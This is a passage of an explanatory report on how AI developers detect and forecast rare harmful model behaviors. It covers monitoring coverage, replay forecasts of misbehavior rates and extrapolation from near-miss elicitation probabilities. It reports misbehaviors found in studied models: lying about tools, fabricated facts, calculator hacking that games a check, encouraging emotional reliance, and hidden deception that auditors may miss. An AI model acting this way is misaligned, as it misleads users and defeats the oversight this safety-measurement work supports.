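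Some occurrences do no damage, so fewer than 1/s injuries happen before the first report. Suppose 1 in 50 people who receive a dangerous answer comes to harm, and people report 1 in 20 injuries and nothing else. Then s is 1/50 × 1/20, or 1 in 1,000, and the 1,000 occurrences before the first report include about 20 injuries. If people also reported dangerous answers that they recognized in time, s would be higher and fewer people would get hurt before the first report.

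The closest published parallel is a simulation in Maro's thesis, which counts both the months until a signal and the extra national cases by then. In it, an imaginary childhood vaccine multiplies the risk of a rare bleeding disorder by five. The disorder would normally appear about once per 445,000 doses in the six weeks after vaccination. Each month, a statistical test compares cases among vaccinated infants with the number expected from past records. Over 10,000 simulated runs, monitoring ended after a median of 11 months, with a signal in 90% of runs. By then the vaccine had caused a median of about 31 extra cases nationally.

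The database covered about 14% of American infants, so each extra case in it corresponded to about seven in the country. This coverage acts like s. Covering twice as many infants would roughly halve the national harm before a signal, apart from the cases that occur during data processing. Giving the vaccine to twice as many infants everywhere would produce the signal sooner without preventing those cases.

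Maro also compared searching more records with searching fewer records more accurately. A crude search of the whole database caught 99% of real cases, but only 52% of the cases it flagged were real. A more careful search raised that share to 79%, but it caught only 59% of real cases and could use only the 40% of the data that included laboratory results. After adjustment for these errors, the median time to detection was 12 months for the crude search and 33 months for the careful one. Maro cautions that reading medical charts to confirm the flagged cases could cancel the crude search's advantage, because charts are slowest to obtain from the largest databases.

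All this assumes that s, the chance that an occurrence is recorded, stays the same as use grows, but it may fall. Suppose staff read 10,000 randomly chosen conversations a day and always recognize the behavior. At 10 million conversations a day, they read one in 1,000, so s is 1 in 1,000. At a billion a day, s is 1 in 100,000, and the average number of occurrences before the first record rises from 1,000 to 100,000. The wait does not get shorter, because staff still read 10,000 conversations a day. For growth to leave the early harm unchanged, the effort spent looking has to grow with use. User reports may grow automatically, because more users means more potential complaints, but the capacity of a review team with a fixed budget does not.

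Raising s tenfold, to 1 in 100, cuts the average number of occurrences before the first record from 1,000 to 100 at any growth rate, but the time saved depends on growth. With 10 million users and no growth, the 95% wait falls from 3,000 days to 300. If the number of users instead doubles every 180 days, the wait falls from 657 days to 199. A developer that judged its monitoring by days saved would undervalue the improvement in a fast-growing product.

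### Why delays cost more at scale

After detection, the behavior goes on occurring until the developer stops it. With constant use and detection at the first record, the expected total is

1/s + pquD

where D is the response delay in days. The second term does rise with the number of users. The following table uses the worked example and a response delay of 30 days.

| Users | Occurrences per day | Up to the first record | During the response delay | Total |
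|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1 | 1,000 | 30 | 1,030 |
| 100 million | 10 | 1,000 | 300 | 1,300 |
| 1 billion | 100 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 |

The two terms are equal when D is 1/(spqu), the average wait for a first record. At 10 million users that wait is 1,000 days, and almost any repair is quicker, so the developer gains most by raising s. At a billion users the wait is 10 days. If the repair then takes a month, halving the repair time prevents 1,500 occurrences, while doubling s prevents 500. A staged release reduces the second term by keeping u small at first, but it does not change 1/s.

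Any other fixed delay, such as the lag between an event and its report, has the same effect. *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions* estimated how much sooner a statistical signal would have appeared if the FDA had received each report within 15 days of the reaction. For severe muscle breakdown in patients taking rosuvastatin, a cholesterol drug, the signal would have appeared 4 to 7 months earlier. It actually appeared 5 to 7 months after the drug's US launch, so late reports accounted for most of the wait.

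AI incidents can also take months to reach a database. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, studied 75 incidents involving self-driving vehicles in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from press coverage, and found an average reporting delay of 170 days. If records of the worked example's behavior took that long to arrive, a billion users would encounter it another 17,000 times during the delay. The delay may well be different for chat assistants, and a developer that searches its own logs doesn't have to wait for press coverage.

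A harm that investigators find sooner can still do more damage first, partly because some delays are fixed. When Maro raised the imaginary vaccine's risk from five times normal to ten times, the median time to the end of monitoring fell from 11 months to 7, but the median number of extra cases rose from 31 to 44. Maro assumed that data took two months to become available. The simulation's figures imply that the more dangerous vaccine causes about seven more cases than the other in those two months, roughly half of the 13-case difference.

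### Harms that take months to develop

The heart-medicine example is a fast harm, because anyone who reads the conversation can see the error at once. Other harms might become visible only after months of conversations, for instance if an assistant gradually made some users dependent on it or encouraged a delusion. If such a harm takes L days to show, nobody can record it before then, and the expected total becomes

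1/s + pqu × (L + D)

Suppose the harmful conversation in the worked example has no visible effect for 180 days. In that time, another 180 such conversations happen at 10 million users, and another 18,000 at a billion. Those 18,000 people have already had the conversation when the first case is discovered, so a faster repair cannot help them, though treatment or a warning might. If the number of users grows exponentially and doubles every 180 days, the expected number of harmful conversations by the first record is about 2,260 instead of 1,000.

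The formula counts harm from single conversations. If the harm builds up over many conversations, exposure is more naturally measured by how many months each person has used the product. A new product might gain 100 million users in its first month, but none of them would have used it for six months, and adding more users would not shorten that wait.

Harms that appear late are also hard to detect in drug safety. Maro's checklist for deciding whether a health database can be used to study a safety question includes whether the harm takes months or years to appear, because patients change insurers and disappear from the records. The delay can also help detect a harm. *Time to onset in statistical signal detection revisited* (Scholl, van Hunsel and colleagues, 2019) tested a method that looks for drugs whose reported reactions begin at an unusual time after the first dose, compared with the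 same reaction to other drugs. The test covered reactions with a median onset of seven days or more, which is still short compared with the months emotional dependence might take to develop.

### When a new version arrives first

The formulas also assume that the behavior continues until someone records it. AI developers often replace a model before that happens. The four OpenAI releases that Williams and colleagues studied came out about 70 days apart on average, and the company had reached GPT-5.6 by early August 2026, according to InternetUA. Medicines stay on sale far longer. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* found that, for drugs launched after 1960 and later withdrawn, the median time from launch to the first published report of the adverse reaction was four years.

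Suppose each version lasts 70 days and the behavior in the worked example disappears with it. These are the calculated results for one version:

| Users | Occurrences in 70 days | Chance of at least one record | Average occurrences before the first record or replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 70 | 7% | 68 |
| 100 million | 700 | 50% | 503 |
| 1 billion | 7,000 | 99.9% | 999 |

Frequent replacement limits the harm that any one version can do. A small product's flawed version is usually replaced before anyone notices the problem, so it does less harm than a larger product's. Early harm can therefore rise with the number of users after all, from 68 occurrences to almost 1,000, leveling off at 1/s. The small product's developer may never learn that the flaw existed, and could reintroduce it.

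How long a version stays in use also limits how rare a behavior can be and still be detected. If a version is used for 70 days and one in 1,000 occurrences is recorded, a billion users give a 95% chance of recording any behavior more common than about 1 in 23 million conversations. With 10 million users, the behavior has to be more common than about 1 in 233,000 conversations for the same chance.

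If the next version has the same flaw, exposure keeps accumulating, but analysts benefit only if they combine records across versions. At 100 million users, four successive versions with the same flaw have a 94% chance of producing at least one record. An analyst who starts a new file for each version would have about an even chance of finding anything in each, and would rarely see enough records in one file to suspect a pattern. Combining versions has a drawback when a flaw is new, as calculator hacking was in GPT-5.1, because conversations with earlier versions make the flaw look rarer than it is.

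### When growth changes who uses the product, and for what

So far p has been a constant, but it is an average over everything people do with the model, and that mix changes as a product spreads. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT for a broader range of tasks over time, and that its users are becoming more diverse across regions and languages. According to Tech Digest, a working paper by OpenAI's economic research team and the Harvard economist David Deming found that the share of conversations in which people were looking for information rose from 14% to 24% in the year to July 2025. A flaw confined to those conversations would have become 1.7 times as common per conversation during that year, even if the model had not changed.

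The effect can be larger for a language that few early users speak. Suppose a behavior occurs in 1 in 100,000 conversations in one language and never in any other. If 10 million users have 1% of their conversations in that language, p is 1 in 10 million, as in the worked example, and the behavior occurs once a day. If the product grows to 100 million users and the language's share rises to 5%, the behavior occurs 50 times a day, compared with the 10 that the simple model predicts.

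The recording probability, s, may change at the same time. If nobody who reviews conversations or reads complaints knows the language, s could be 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, and the first record would come after an average of 10,000 occurrences. Years of safe use in English would not be evidence against this behavior. Past safe use is also no evidence against flaws in a new tool, such as access to a user's email, because exposure to those flaws begins on the day the tool becomes available.

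Early users may also differ from later ones in less obvious ways. When Maro fitted growth curves to the 22 medicines, models with separate groups of early and late adopters generally fitted better than models with a single group, although many of their estimates were too uncertain to be reliable. One explanation, from research Maro cites, is that the first patients to try a drug are often those for whom existing treatments have not worked. If so, safety findings from the first months may not apply to people who start the drug later. Early users of an AI product might similarly be more technically skilled than later ones, and quicker to recognize and report a bad answer. In that case, s would fall as the product reached a wider public.

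Growth can also cause a false alarm. In the worked example with exponential growth, the average number of records per day doubles every 180 days even though the model becomes no more dangerous. Abraham and colleagues point out that the number of incidents in a public database depends on the true rate of harm, how much the system is used and how readily people report harm. They therefore reserve the label "rapid expansion" for incidents that increase faster than the system's use.

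Applying that test requires a measure of exposure. For self-driving vehicles, the researchers could use the autonomous miles that companies report to California's Department of Motor Vehicles. For deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video of real people), they had to estimate use from the number of programmers who had bookmarked eight popular software projects, halving the weight of each bookmark every two years. For a chat assistant, the developer has the necessary counts, but outsiders must largely rely on totals that companies occasionally announce. Those totals rarely distinguish between versions, languages or lengths of conversation, so if reports of harm double, an outsider usually cannot tell whether the product has become more dangerous or is just being used more.

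## How many kinds of rare behavior are still undiscovered?

A new model may have many rare harmful behaviors that nobody has described, each with its own rate. Suppose there are K kinds, and kind i occurs in a share pᵢ of conversations. The chance that kind i appears at least once in n conversations is 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, so the expected number of kinds that have appeared is

S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

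Kinds much more common than 1/n have almost certainly appeared, while much rarer ones almost certainly have not. The graph of S(n) against n is a *discovery curve*, and its shape depends on the mix of common and rare kinds.

The simplest mix is an even spread on a logarithmic scale, with as many kinds of behavior occurring at rates between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 as between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, and so on. Each tenfold rise in exposure then reveals about the same number of new kinds. Suppose that number is 10, testers held 10,000 conversations before release, and users hold a billion conversations a day afterward. The first day brings five tenfold rises, so about 50 new kinds appear. About 10 more appear by day 10, another 10 by day 100, and another 10 by day 1,000, almost three years after release.

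These are first occurrences, which may go unrecorded. If the recording probability s is 1 in 1,000 for every kind, a first record needs about 1,000 times as much exposure as a first occurrence, or three tenfold rises. At any moment, about 30 kinds have therefore occurred without being recorded. This backlog stays about the same size as use grows, because new kinds occur as fast as earlier ones are recorded. Raising s to 1 in 100 cuts the backlog to about 20 kinds.

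### Estimating the unseen from the barely seen

Nobody knows the rates pᵢ, so S(n) can't be calculated directly. Ecologists have the same problem when they sample animals in a forest and want to know how many species they missed. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes how Fisher, Corbet and Williams used counts of rarely seen species to study the unseen ones, and how Efron and Thisted later treated Shakespeare's words as species.

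The *Good-Turing estimate* gives the chance that the next conversation contains a kind not seen before:

f₁/n

Here f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once in n conversations. If kind i appears in a conversation with probability pᵢ, the chance that it appears exactly once in n conversations is n × pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Summing over all kinds and dividing by n gives the expected value of f₁/n, which is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. This is also the expected combined rate of the kinds not seen in n − 1 conversations, which is nearly the same as the rate for n conversations. The argument needs no assumption about how many kinds exist or how common they are.

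If auditors read 700,000 conversations and find seven kinds of misbehavior that each appear once, the estimated share of conversations containing a kind they have not seen is 7/700,000, or 1 in 100,000. At a billion conversations a day, that would be about 10,000 conversations daily. This rate covers all unseen kinds combined, whereas OpenAI's threshold of 2.86 in 100,000 applied to each unknown kind separately.

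Seven is a small count, so the estimate is rough. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes an error guarantee, due to McAllester and Ortiz, that holds for any set of rates. For 700,000 conversations and 95% confidence, the guarantee is about ±0.6 percentage points, or roughly 600 times the estimate. Treating the seven as a Poisson count gives a more useful but less certain range of 0.4 to 2.1 in 100,000. If no kind appeared exactly once, the estimate would be zero, and the same Poisson reasoning would give an upper bound of about 3/n.

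Estimating the *number* of unseen kinds is harder, because any number of extremely rare kinds could exist without affecting the sample. The statistician Anne Chao found a minimum:

unseen kinds ≥ f₁²/(2f₂)

where f₂ is the number of kinds seen exactly twice. To see why, write λᵢ = npᵢ for the expected number of occurrences of kind i. The expected numbers of kinds seen zero, one and two times are about Σe^(−λᵢ), Σλᵢe^(−λᵢ) and Σ½λᵢ²e^(−λᵢ). By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the square of the middle sum is at most the first sum times twice the last, and rearranging gives the bound. If the auditors also found three kinds that appeared twice, at least 49/6, or about eight, kinds remain unseen.

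The true number may be far higher. If the frequencies of these behaviors are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, seven kinds seen once imply about 16 new kinds (7 × ln 10) for each tenfold increase in the number of conversations, or about 50 new kinds by the billionth conversation. *Knowing when to stop* (2025), which estimates how many chants are missing from a catalog of plainchant, prefers Chao's formula because it is unlikely to overstate the value of further cataloging. But for a developer looking for harms, an underestimate is more dangerous than an overestimate.

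### What software faults show

The best-known evidence on how fault rates are distributed comes from Edward Adams, who studied failure reports for nine widely used IBM products and published the results in 1984. Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality-Control*, reprint his data in eight classes, from faults a user would meet once in 1.58 years to those a user would meet once in 5,000 years. The table combines neighboring classes, so the faults in each row are about ten times rarer than those in the row above.

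| Years of use per failure | Share of faults | Share of failures a typical user would see |
|---|---|---|
| 1.58 to 5 | 1.4% | 53.7% |
| 15.8 to 50 | 7.7% | 31.0% |
| 158 to 500 | 29.3% | 12.3% |
| 1,580 to 5,000 | 61.6% | 2.9% |

People could observe a fault that occurs once every 5,000 years on a single machine only because so many machines ran the same program. Across 5,000 machines, such a fault appears about once a year.

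If faults were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, each row would hold a quarter of them. In Adams's data the rarer rows hold more, so each tenfold rise in exposure would reveal more new faults than the last. The increase from row to row slows toward the rare end, from more than fivefold between the first two rows to about twofold between the last two. Brady, Anderson and Ball, in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, likewise find that an even spread fits only the lower rates. Some of the slowing may be an artifact, since Adams could count only faults that somebody had already hit. Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, calls the data set tiny but says it is one of the few public ones that record how much people used the software.

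Most of these faults do little damage individually. Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, worked out how much they can do together. They assume that a program starts with K faults, that each has a constant rate, and that developers fix every fault the first time it causes a failure. In terms of conversations, the argument runs as follows:

1. A fault with rate p gets through n conversations without occurring with probability e^(−pn).
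2. Its expected contribution to the failure rate after that is p × e^(−pn). Common faults contribute little because developers have probably fixed them, and rare faults contribute little because they are rare.
3. The contribution is largest when p = 1/n, where it equals 1/(e·n), with e ≈ 2.718.
4. All K faults together therefore contribute at most K/(e·n).

With 100 faults at release and a billion conversations on the first day, undiscovered faults would affect at most about 37 conversations on the second day. This bound assumes that someone notices every fault the first time it occurs. If each fault has to occur d times before anyone corrects it, the bound is d times higher. If each occurrence has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being recorded, the effect is the same as d = 1,000, and the bound becomes about 37,000 conversations a day after one day, 3,700 after ten days and 370 after 100.

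The bound assumes the worst case, in which every fault occurs at the same, most damaging rate. Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that if the rates are spread evenly over five powers of ten, the true failure rate is about a quarter of the bound. They also compare the bound with records from Brazil's Tropico-R telephone switches. The switches sometimes ran more than ten times longer between failures than the bound's minimum, but reliability fell late in the record, apparently because operators were installing switches at new sites, where different use triggered different faults.

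Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018) applies the ecologists' estimates to *fuzzers*, programs that feed another program huge numbers of random inputs to make it fail. It treats each input as an animal and each path that the input takes through the code as a species. In one demonstration, a fuzzer ran for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a library that many browsers use to display images. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, 95 paths had come up exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate was therefore one new path for every 1.3 million inputs, or about one every 15 minutes, down from one every minute and a half at 12 hours. The obvious alternative, an estimate based on the time since the last discovery, changed by a factor of up to 10,000 within seconds.

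Estimates of how many paths remained undiscovered were less accurate. Chao's formula implied a total of about 6,370 paths after 12 hours but only about 5,200 after 24. By the end of the week, the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths and the estimated total was 5,408. The formula gives a minimum only on average, and it assumes random sampling, whereas this fuzzer chooses new inputs based on what earlier ones revealed. Choosing inputs this way also made a forecast of how much code the fuzzer would reach too low. Ten minutes into the run, Böhme's method predicted 71.7% coverage at 15 minutes, but the actual figure was 83.3%. People who share jailbreaks could cause similar jumps in the number of harmful behaviors found in a chat assistant.

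*Fuzzing* (Böhme and Falk, 2020) extended this work to almost 300 programs. According to a researcher's summary of the paper, each additional vulnerability took exponentially more time to find. A tester would need exponentially more machines to keep finding them at a steady pace. For a fast-growing AI product, the growth in use has the same effect as adding machines. If use doubles every 180 days and each tenfold rise reveals 10 new kinds of rare behavior, about three new kinds appear every 180 days.

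### Applying the estimates to language models

Researchers have begun to use these statistics on language models, but there seems to be no published Good-Turing or Chao estimate for harmful behaviors in real conversations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* applies Good-Turing to facts that occur only once in training data. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) estimates how many different meanings a model's answers to a question could have.

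The most closely related work, *The Architecture of Errors* (2026), postulates that the number of known failure types grows with the logarithm of the number of failures examined. According to the paper, nobody has yet measured this relationship. A developer with labeled logs could measure it by counting the kinds of misbehavior in random samples of 7,000, 70,000 and 700,000 conversations.

Even a good curve would not justify a long extrapolation. According to Böhme, ecologists normally project only to about twice their sample size. Going from 700,000 conversations to a billion is a 1,400-fold increase.

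**Deciding what counts as a kind.** Two paths through a program are either the same or different, but it takes judgment to decide whether flattering a user's business plan and flattering a user's poem are one behavior or two. That judgment can greatly affect estimates of what is still undiscovered. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) grouped short pieces of model-written text by the words they shared. With a fine grouping, almost every piece counted as its own kind, and the estimated chance of finding a new kind stayed near 100% however many pieces the researchers collected.

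A single classification decision can matter when the counts are small. The table shows the effect of changing one classification in the audit where seven kinds were seen once and three were seen twice.

| Classification | Seen once | Seen twice | Chance of a new kind | Minimum unseen kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first counted | 7 | 3 | 1.0 in 100,000 | 8 |
| Two single cases merged into one kind | 5 | 4 | 0.7 in 100,000 | 3 |
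| One pair split into two kinds | 9 | 2 | 1.3 in 100,000 | 20 |

The Good-Turing estimate of the chance of a new kind varies by about 30% either way, while the estimated minimum number of unseen kinds ranges from 3 to 20. The Good-Turing estimate is therefore safer to report.

A fuzzer's instruments automatically identify every path, even one that comes up once in a billion inputs, but a grader that sorts conversations into fixed categories can't report a new kind of behavior. Open-ended auditors can, but both estimates rely on f₁, the number of kinds seen exactly once, and auditors are most likely to dismiss those kinds as flukes. If they report only patterns with several examples, f₁ will be zero and the estimate will suggest that nothing is left to find. False alarms raise the estimates, because a strange but harmless conversation may be counted as a new kind seen once. Even with careful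 auditors, f₁/n estimates only the chance of a new kind that they would recognize. It excludes behaviors they always overlook, such as a well-hidden deception.

**Changing the model.** Bishop and Bloomfield's argument also covers upgrades, because a fault introduced by an upgrade follows the same formula, counting from the upgrade. Suppose a model with a billion conversations a day is replaced after 70 days, and s is 1 in 1,000. The new version has 10 new kinds of misbehavior, plus whatever remains of the 90 that the old version had at release. One day after the upgrade, the remaining old kinds can affect at most about 470 conversations a day, and the 10 new ones at most about 3,700.

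This calculation assumes that a repair removes the whole fault and doesn't affect other faults. Neither assumption is safe for a language model. OpenAI's October 2025 changes were only a partial repair, and further training to suppress one behavior may make another more common. Repairs to ordinary software can also cause new failures. According to Cobb and Mills, Adams traced most of the failures he studied to an earlier attempt to fix something else.

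## How much can be forecast before release?

The formulas for waiting time and early harm depend on p, the share of conversations that contain a behavior, and nobody knows p for a model that has no users yet. Developers can estimate it by having the new model respond to past user conversations and counting how often it misbehaves. They can also measure how close the model comes to misbehaving on a small set of prompts and extrapolate to a much larger number. Counting works only for behaviors common enough to appear in the sample. Extrapolation can cover rarer ones, but it requires assumptions that are hard to check before release.

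### Replaying past conversations

Williams and colleagues call their replay method *deployment simulation*. It has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has described before.
4. Write fixed grading instructions for every kind of misbehavior, old and new, and have a grader label the replies. The share it flags is the forecast.
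5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results.

The new model writes only one reply per conversation, so a replay leaves out how the user would respond and what the model would do next. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

The researchers tested the method on OpenAI's reasoning models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. About 700,000 of their 1.3 million real conversations were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 were with each of the three earlier models. Their graders looked for 20 categories of behavior. Eleven covered forbidden content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the others covered dishonesty, such as inventing search results.

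For categories whose real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one version to the next, the replays predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time. OpenAI's existing tests, which reuse prompts that made earlier models misbehave, were right 54% of the time.

These percentages come from only 13 cases, of which the replays got 12 right and the existing tests 7. All 13 concern forbidden content, because the existing tests cover nothing else. Three of the existing tests' six misses were for extremist content. The real rate rose, fell and rose again, but no version failed any of the extremist content test prompts, so the tests did not show which way the rate would move. Over all 27 comparisons, including small changes, the replays were right 20 times and the existing tests 16.

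The forecast rates were also fairly close to the real ones. Across 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of three releases), the correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

However, a high correlation is easy to achieve here, because some categories are more than 100 times as common as others and most of that difference persists between versions. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the replays and about 0.87 for a forecast that assumes every behavior stays as common as it was in GPT-5.2. The median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both.

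### Where the replay forecasts failed

Before seeing the real GPT-5.4 data, the researchers predicted that replays would give better forecasts than the previous version's rates, but the results did not support this. They scored each forecast by how surprising the real counts would be if the forecast were correct. The replays scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average. Three categories dominate that average. The replays did much better on lying about tools and much worse on fabricated facts and calculator hacking.

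| Category | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |

All rates are per 100,000 replies. The forecast was too low for 8 of the 11 kinds of forbidden content, and a low forecast is more dangerous than a high one when deciding whether to release a system.

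The replays predicted the new rates better than the previous version's rates did in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. A developer cannot know beforehand which categories will change, so the overall result, 11 of 20, is the fairer test. Still, the replays can predict an increase, which is impossible if one assumes that the old rates will continue. They correctly predicted that the rate of lying about tools would triple.

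The team registered one set of GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. It then made its simulation more realistic and registered a second set after release, on April 20, one day before looking at the real results. Neither set significantly outperformed the old rates. The replays scored better than the existing tests, but the team does not treat this finding as confirmed because it corrected an error in its analysis of those tests after seeing the results.

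The forecast for calculator hacking had the largest error. At a billion replies a day, the forecast rate would produce 17,000 cases daily, while the real rate would produce 352,000. The researchers traced most of the large errors to the replay setup. They did this by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4, which would have reproduced the real rates if the setup had been perfectly realistic. Without the error from the setup, the worst forecast in any category would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5.

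The researchers suspect the forecast errors arose mainly because they generated replies through different software from the live product's, a mismatch they have since fixed. If they are right, future forecasts should be considerably better, but that needs testing on a new release. Even when a replay exposes a new behavior, as the retrospective test with GPT-5.1 did, its estimate of how common the behavior is can be far off.

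### What replays cannot measure

OpenAI puts the lowest rate it could measure at about 1 in 200,000 messages. A sample of 200,000 replies has a 37% chance of containing no examples of a behavior that rare, but at a billion replies a day the behavior would occur 5,000 times. The lowest measurable rate falls only in proportion to the number of replays, so a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-10-million behavior requires 30 million replies. The limit is higher for misbehavior that nobody has yet described, at 2.86 in 100,000 (about 1 in 35,000) in the GPT-5.4 audit.

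The forecasts also apply only to the kind of use in the sample. The main study left out business accounts, other companies' software, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A coding agent may edit files or send requests over a network, so testing an unreleased model on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues replayed about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own employees, using a second model to imitate the tools. That model had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that date, a database of earlier tool responses and, read-only, some services. When another model had to pick the real session from a pair of one real and one simulated, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing. When the tool imitator lacked these resources, the figure was only 11.6%. Replays may therefore work for coding agents too,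 at least where the developer has a full record of the code.

The mix of uses can also shift after release. The researchers think sampling from the most recent weeks would reduce the resulting error, but those samples would still miss uses that first appear after release.

### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's logs, but they can replay WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations. Its creators gathered them between April 2023 and May 2024 by offering free access to older ChatGPT models in return for permission to publish the chats. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the rates of misbehavior with those in real use.

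The old chats in WildChat were surprisingly informative. Among categories whose rates spanned four orders of magnitude, 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate, and the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.65. When given these chats, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking about as often as in real use, although the models in the original chats had never done it. For the three releases in the main study, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. In 64% of cases, forecasts from WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more, compared with 50% for guessing.

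The errors were about 37 times larger for six categories related to tools and longer tasks, such as lying about tools. About two-thirds of the sampled chats had at most two user messages, so they offered few chances for such failures. Outsiders also usually cannot see a model's private reasoning, which helps a grader recognize deception. Hiding that reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behavior only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

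By the rule of three, a behavior must occur in about 3 of every 100,000 replies to have a 95% chance of appearing in a sample of 100,000. A public replay can therefore compare common failures across companies, which no company's private logs can do. Sheahan and Carroll did this for 15 models from four developers, with 10,000 prompts each. Their ranking closely matched one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for provoking severe misbehavior in invented scenarios. They caution that both rankings may mostly reflect ordinary failures, such as made-up facts, rather than the rare, severe ones Petri is meant to find.

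### Extrapolating from near misses

A replay counts every harmless reply the same, even if the model came close to misbehaving. Anthropic's method, which Erik Jones, Meg Tong and colleagues developed in 2025, accounts for how close the model came. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal 999 times and a harmful answer once. A prompt's *elicitation probability* is the chance that it produces the harmful behavior.

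Testers can estimate this probability by sampling many replies to the same prompt. They can also calculate the probability of a particular answer directly by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word or word fragment (*token*). This works even for answers too unlikely to appear in any practical number of samples.

Most of the danger in a large set of prompts comes from the few with the highest elicitation probabilities. The researchers therefore forecast how the highest probability grows as the number of prompts increases:

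1. Measure the elicitation probability, p, of each of m test prompts. (Here p belongs to a single prompt and is not the rate across all conversations.)
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. For each of the ten highest scores, calculate S, the share of test prompts that score at least as high. The highest score has S = 1/m, the second highest 2/m, and so on.
4. Fit a straight line to those ten points: ln S = aψ + b, where a is negative.
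5. To forecast the highest score among n prompts, set S = 1/n and solve for ψ, which gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a.
6. Convert the score back into a probability, p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of record floods and similar events. For many distributions, the largest values in big samples tend toward one of three standard shapes. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of S falls in a straight line at high scores. The researchers assume their scores behave this way, so they call the method the *Gumbel-tail* fit.

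Suppose testers try 1,000 prompts. The riskiest has a 1 in 1 million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the tenth riskiest has a 1 in 100 million chance. Their scores are −2.63 and −2.91, and their values of ln S are −6.91 and −4.61. A line through these two points has slope a ≈ −8.0 and intercept b ≈ −27.9. For 100,000 prompts, ln n is 11.5, so the forecast score for the riskiest prompt is −2.05, or a probability of about 1 in 2,400.

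| Number of prompts | Forecast for the riskiest prompt |
|---|---|
| 1,000 (tested) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 340 |

The testers would have seen no harmful answers, yet they could predict that a wider release would include a prompt that produces one once in a few thousand attempts. In this example, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the exponent by three-quarters, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴·⁵ and then to about 10⁻³·⁴.

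Risk can also be measured in three ways that don't focus on the riskiest prompt. If all 100,000 prompts follow the fitted line and people use each one once, the chance of at least one harmful answer, which Anthropic calls the *aggregate risk*, is about 1 in 600. The average chance per prompt is about 1 in 60 million. The third measure, the *behavior frequency*, is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%.

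### How accurate the extrapolation was

In the main test, the researchers had a model write 100,000 prompts on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts and checked them against much larger sets. For comparison, they also fitted a bell curve to all the scores, which assumes that −ln p is log-normally distributed. Ordinary prompts largely determine that method's forecast for the most dangerous ones.

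The errors are in powers of ten, so an average error of 1 means forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 10. The table converts these averages into factors.

| Quantity forecast | Typical error, Gumbel-tail | Typical error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Riskiest prompt, misuse | 50 times | 250 times |
| Behavior frequency, misuse (1,000 test prompts) | 6 times | 11,000 times |
| Aggregate risk, misuse (1,000 test prompts) | 20 times | 320 times |
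| Behavior frequency, misaligned actions | 11 times | 13,000 times |

The Gumbel-tail fit is clearly better, though its typical error, a factor of 50, is large. Many of the probabilities were so small that an error of that size would not matter in practice. When forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000, the method was within a factor of 10 for 86% of the misuse forecasts. It underestimated the riskiest prompt 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. An underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

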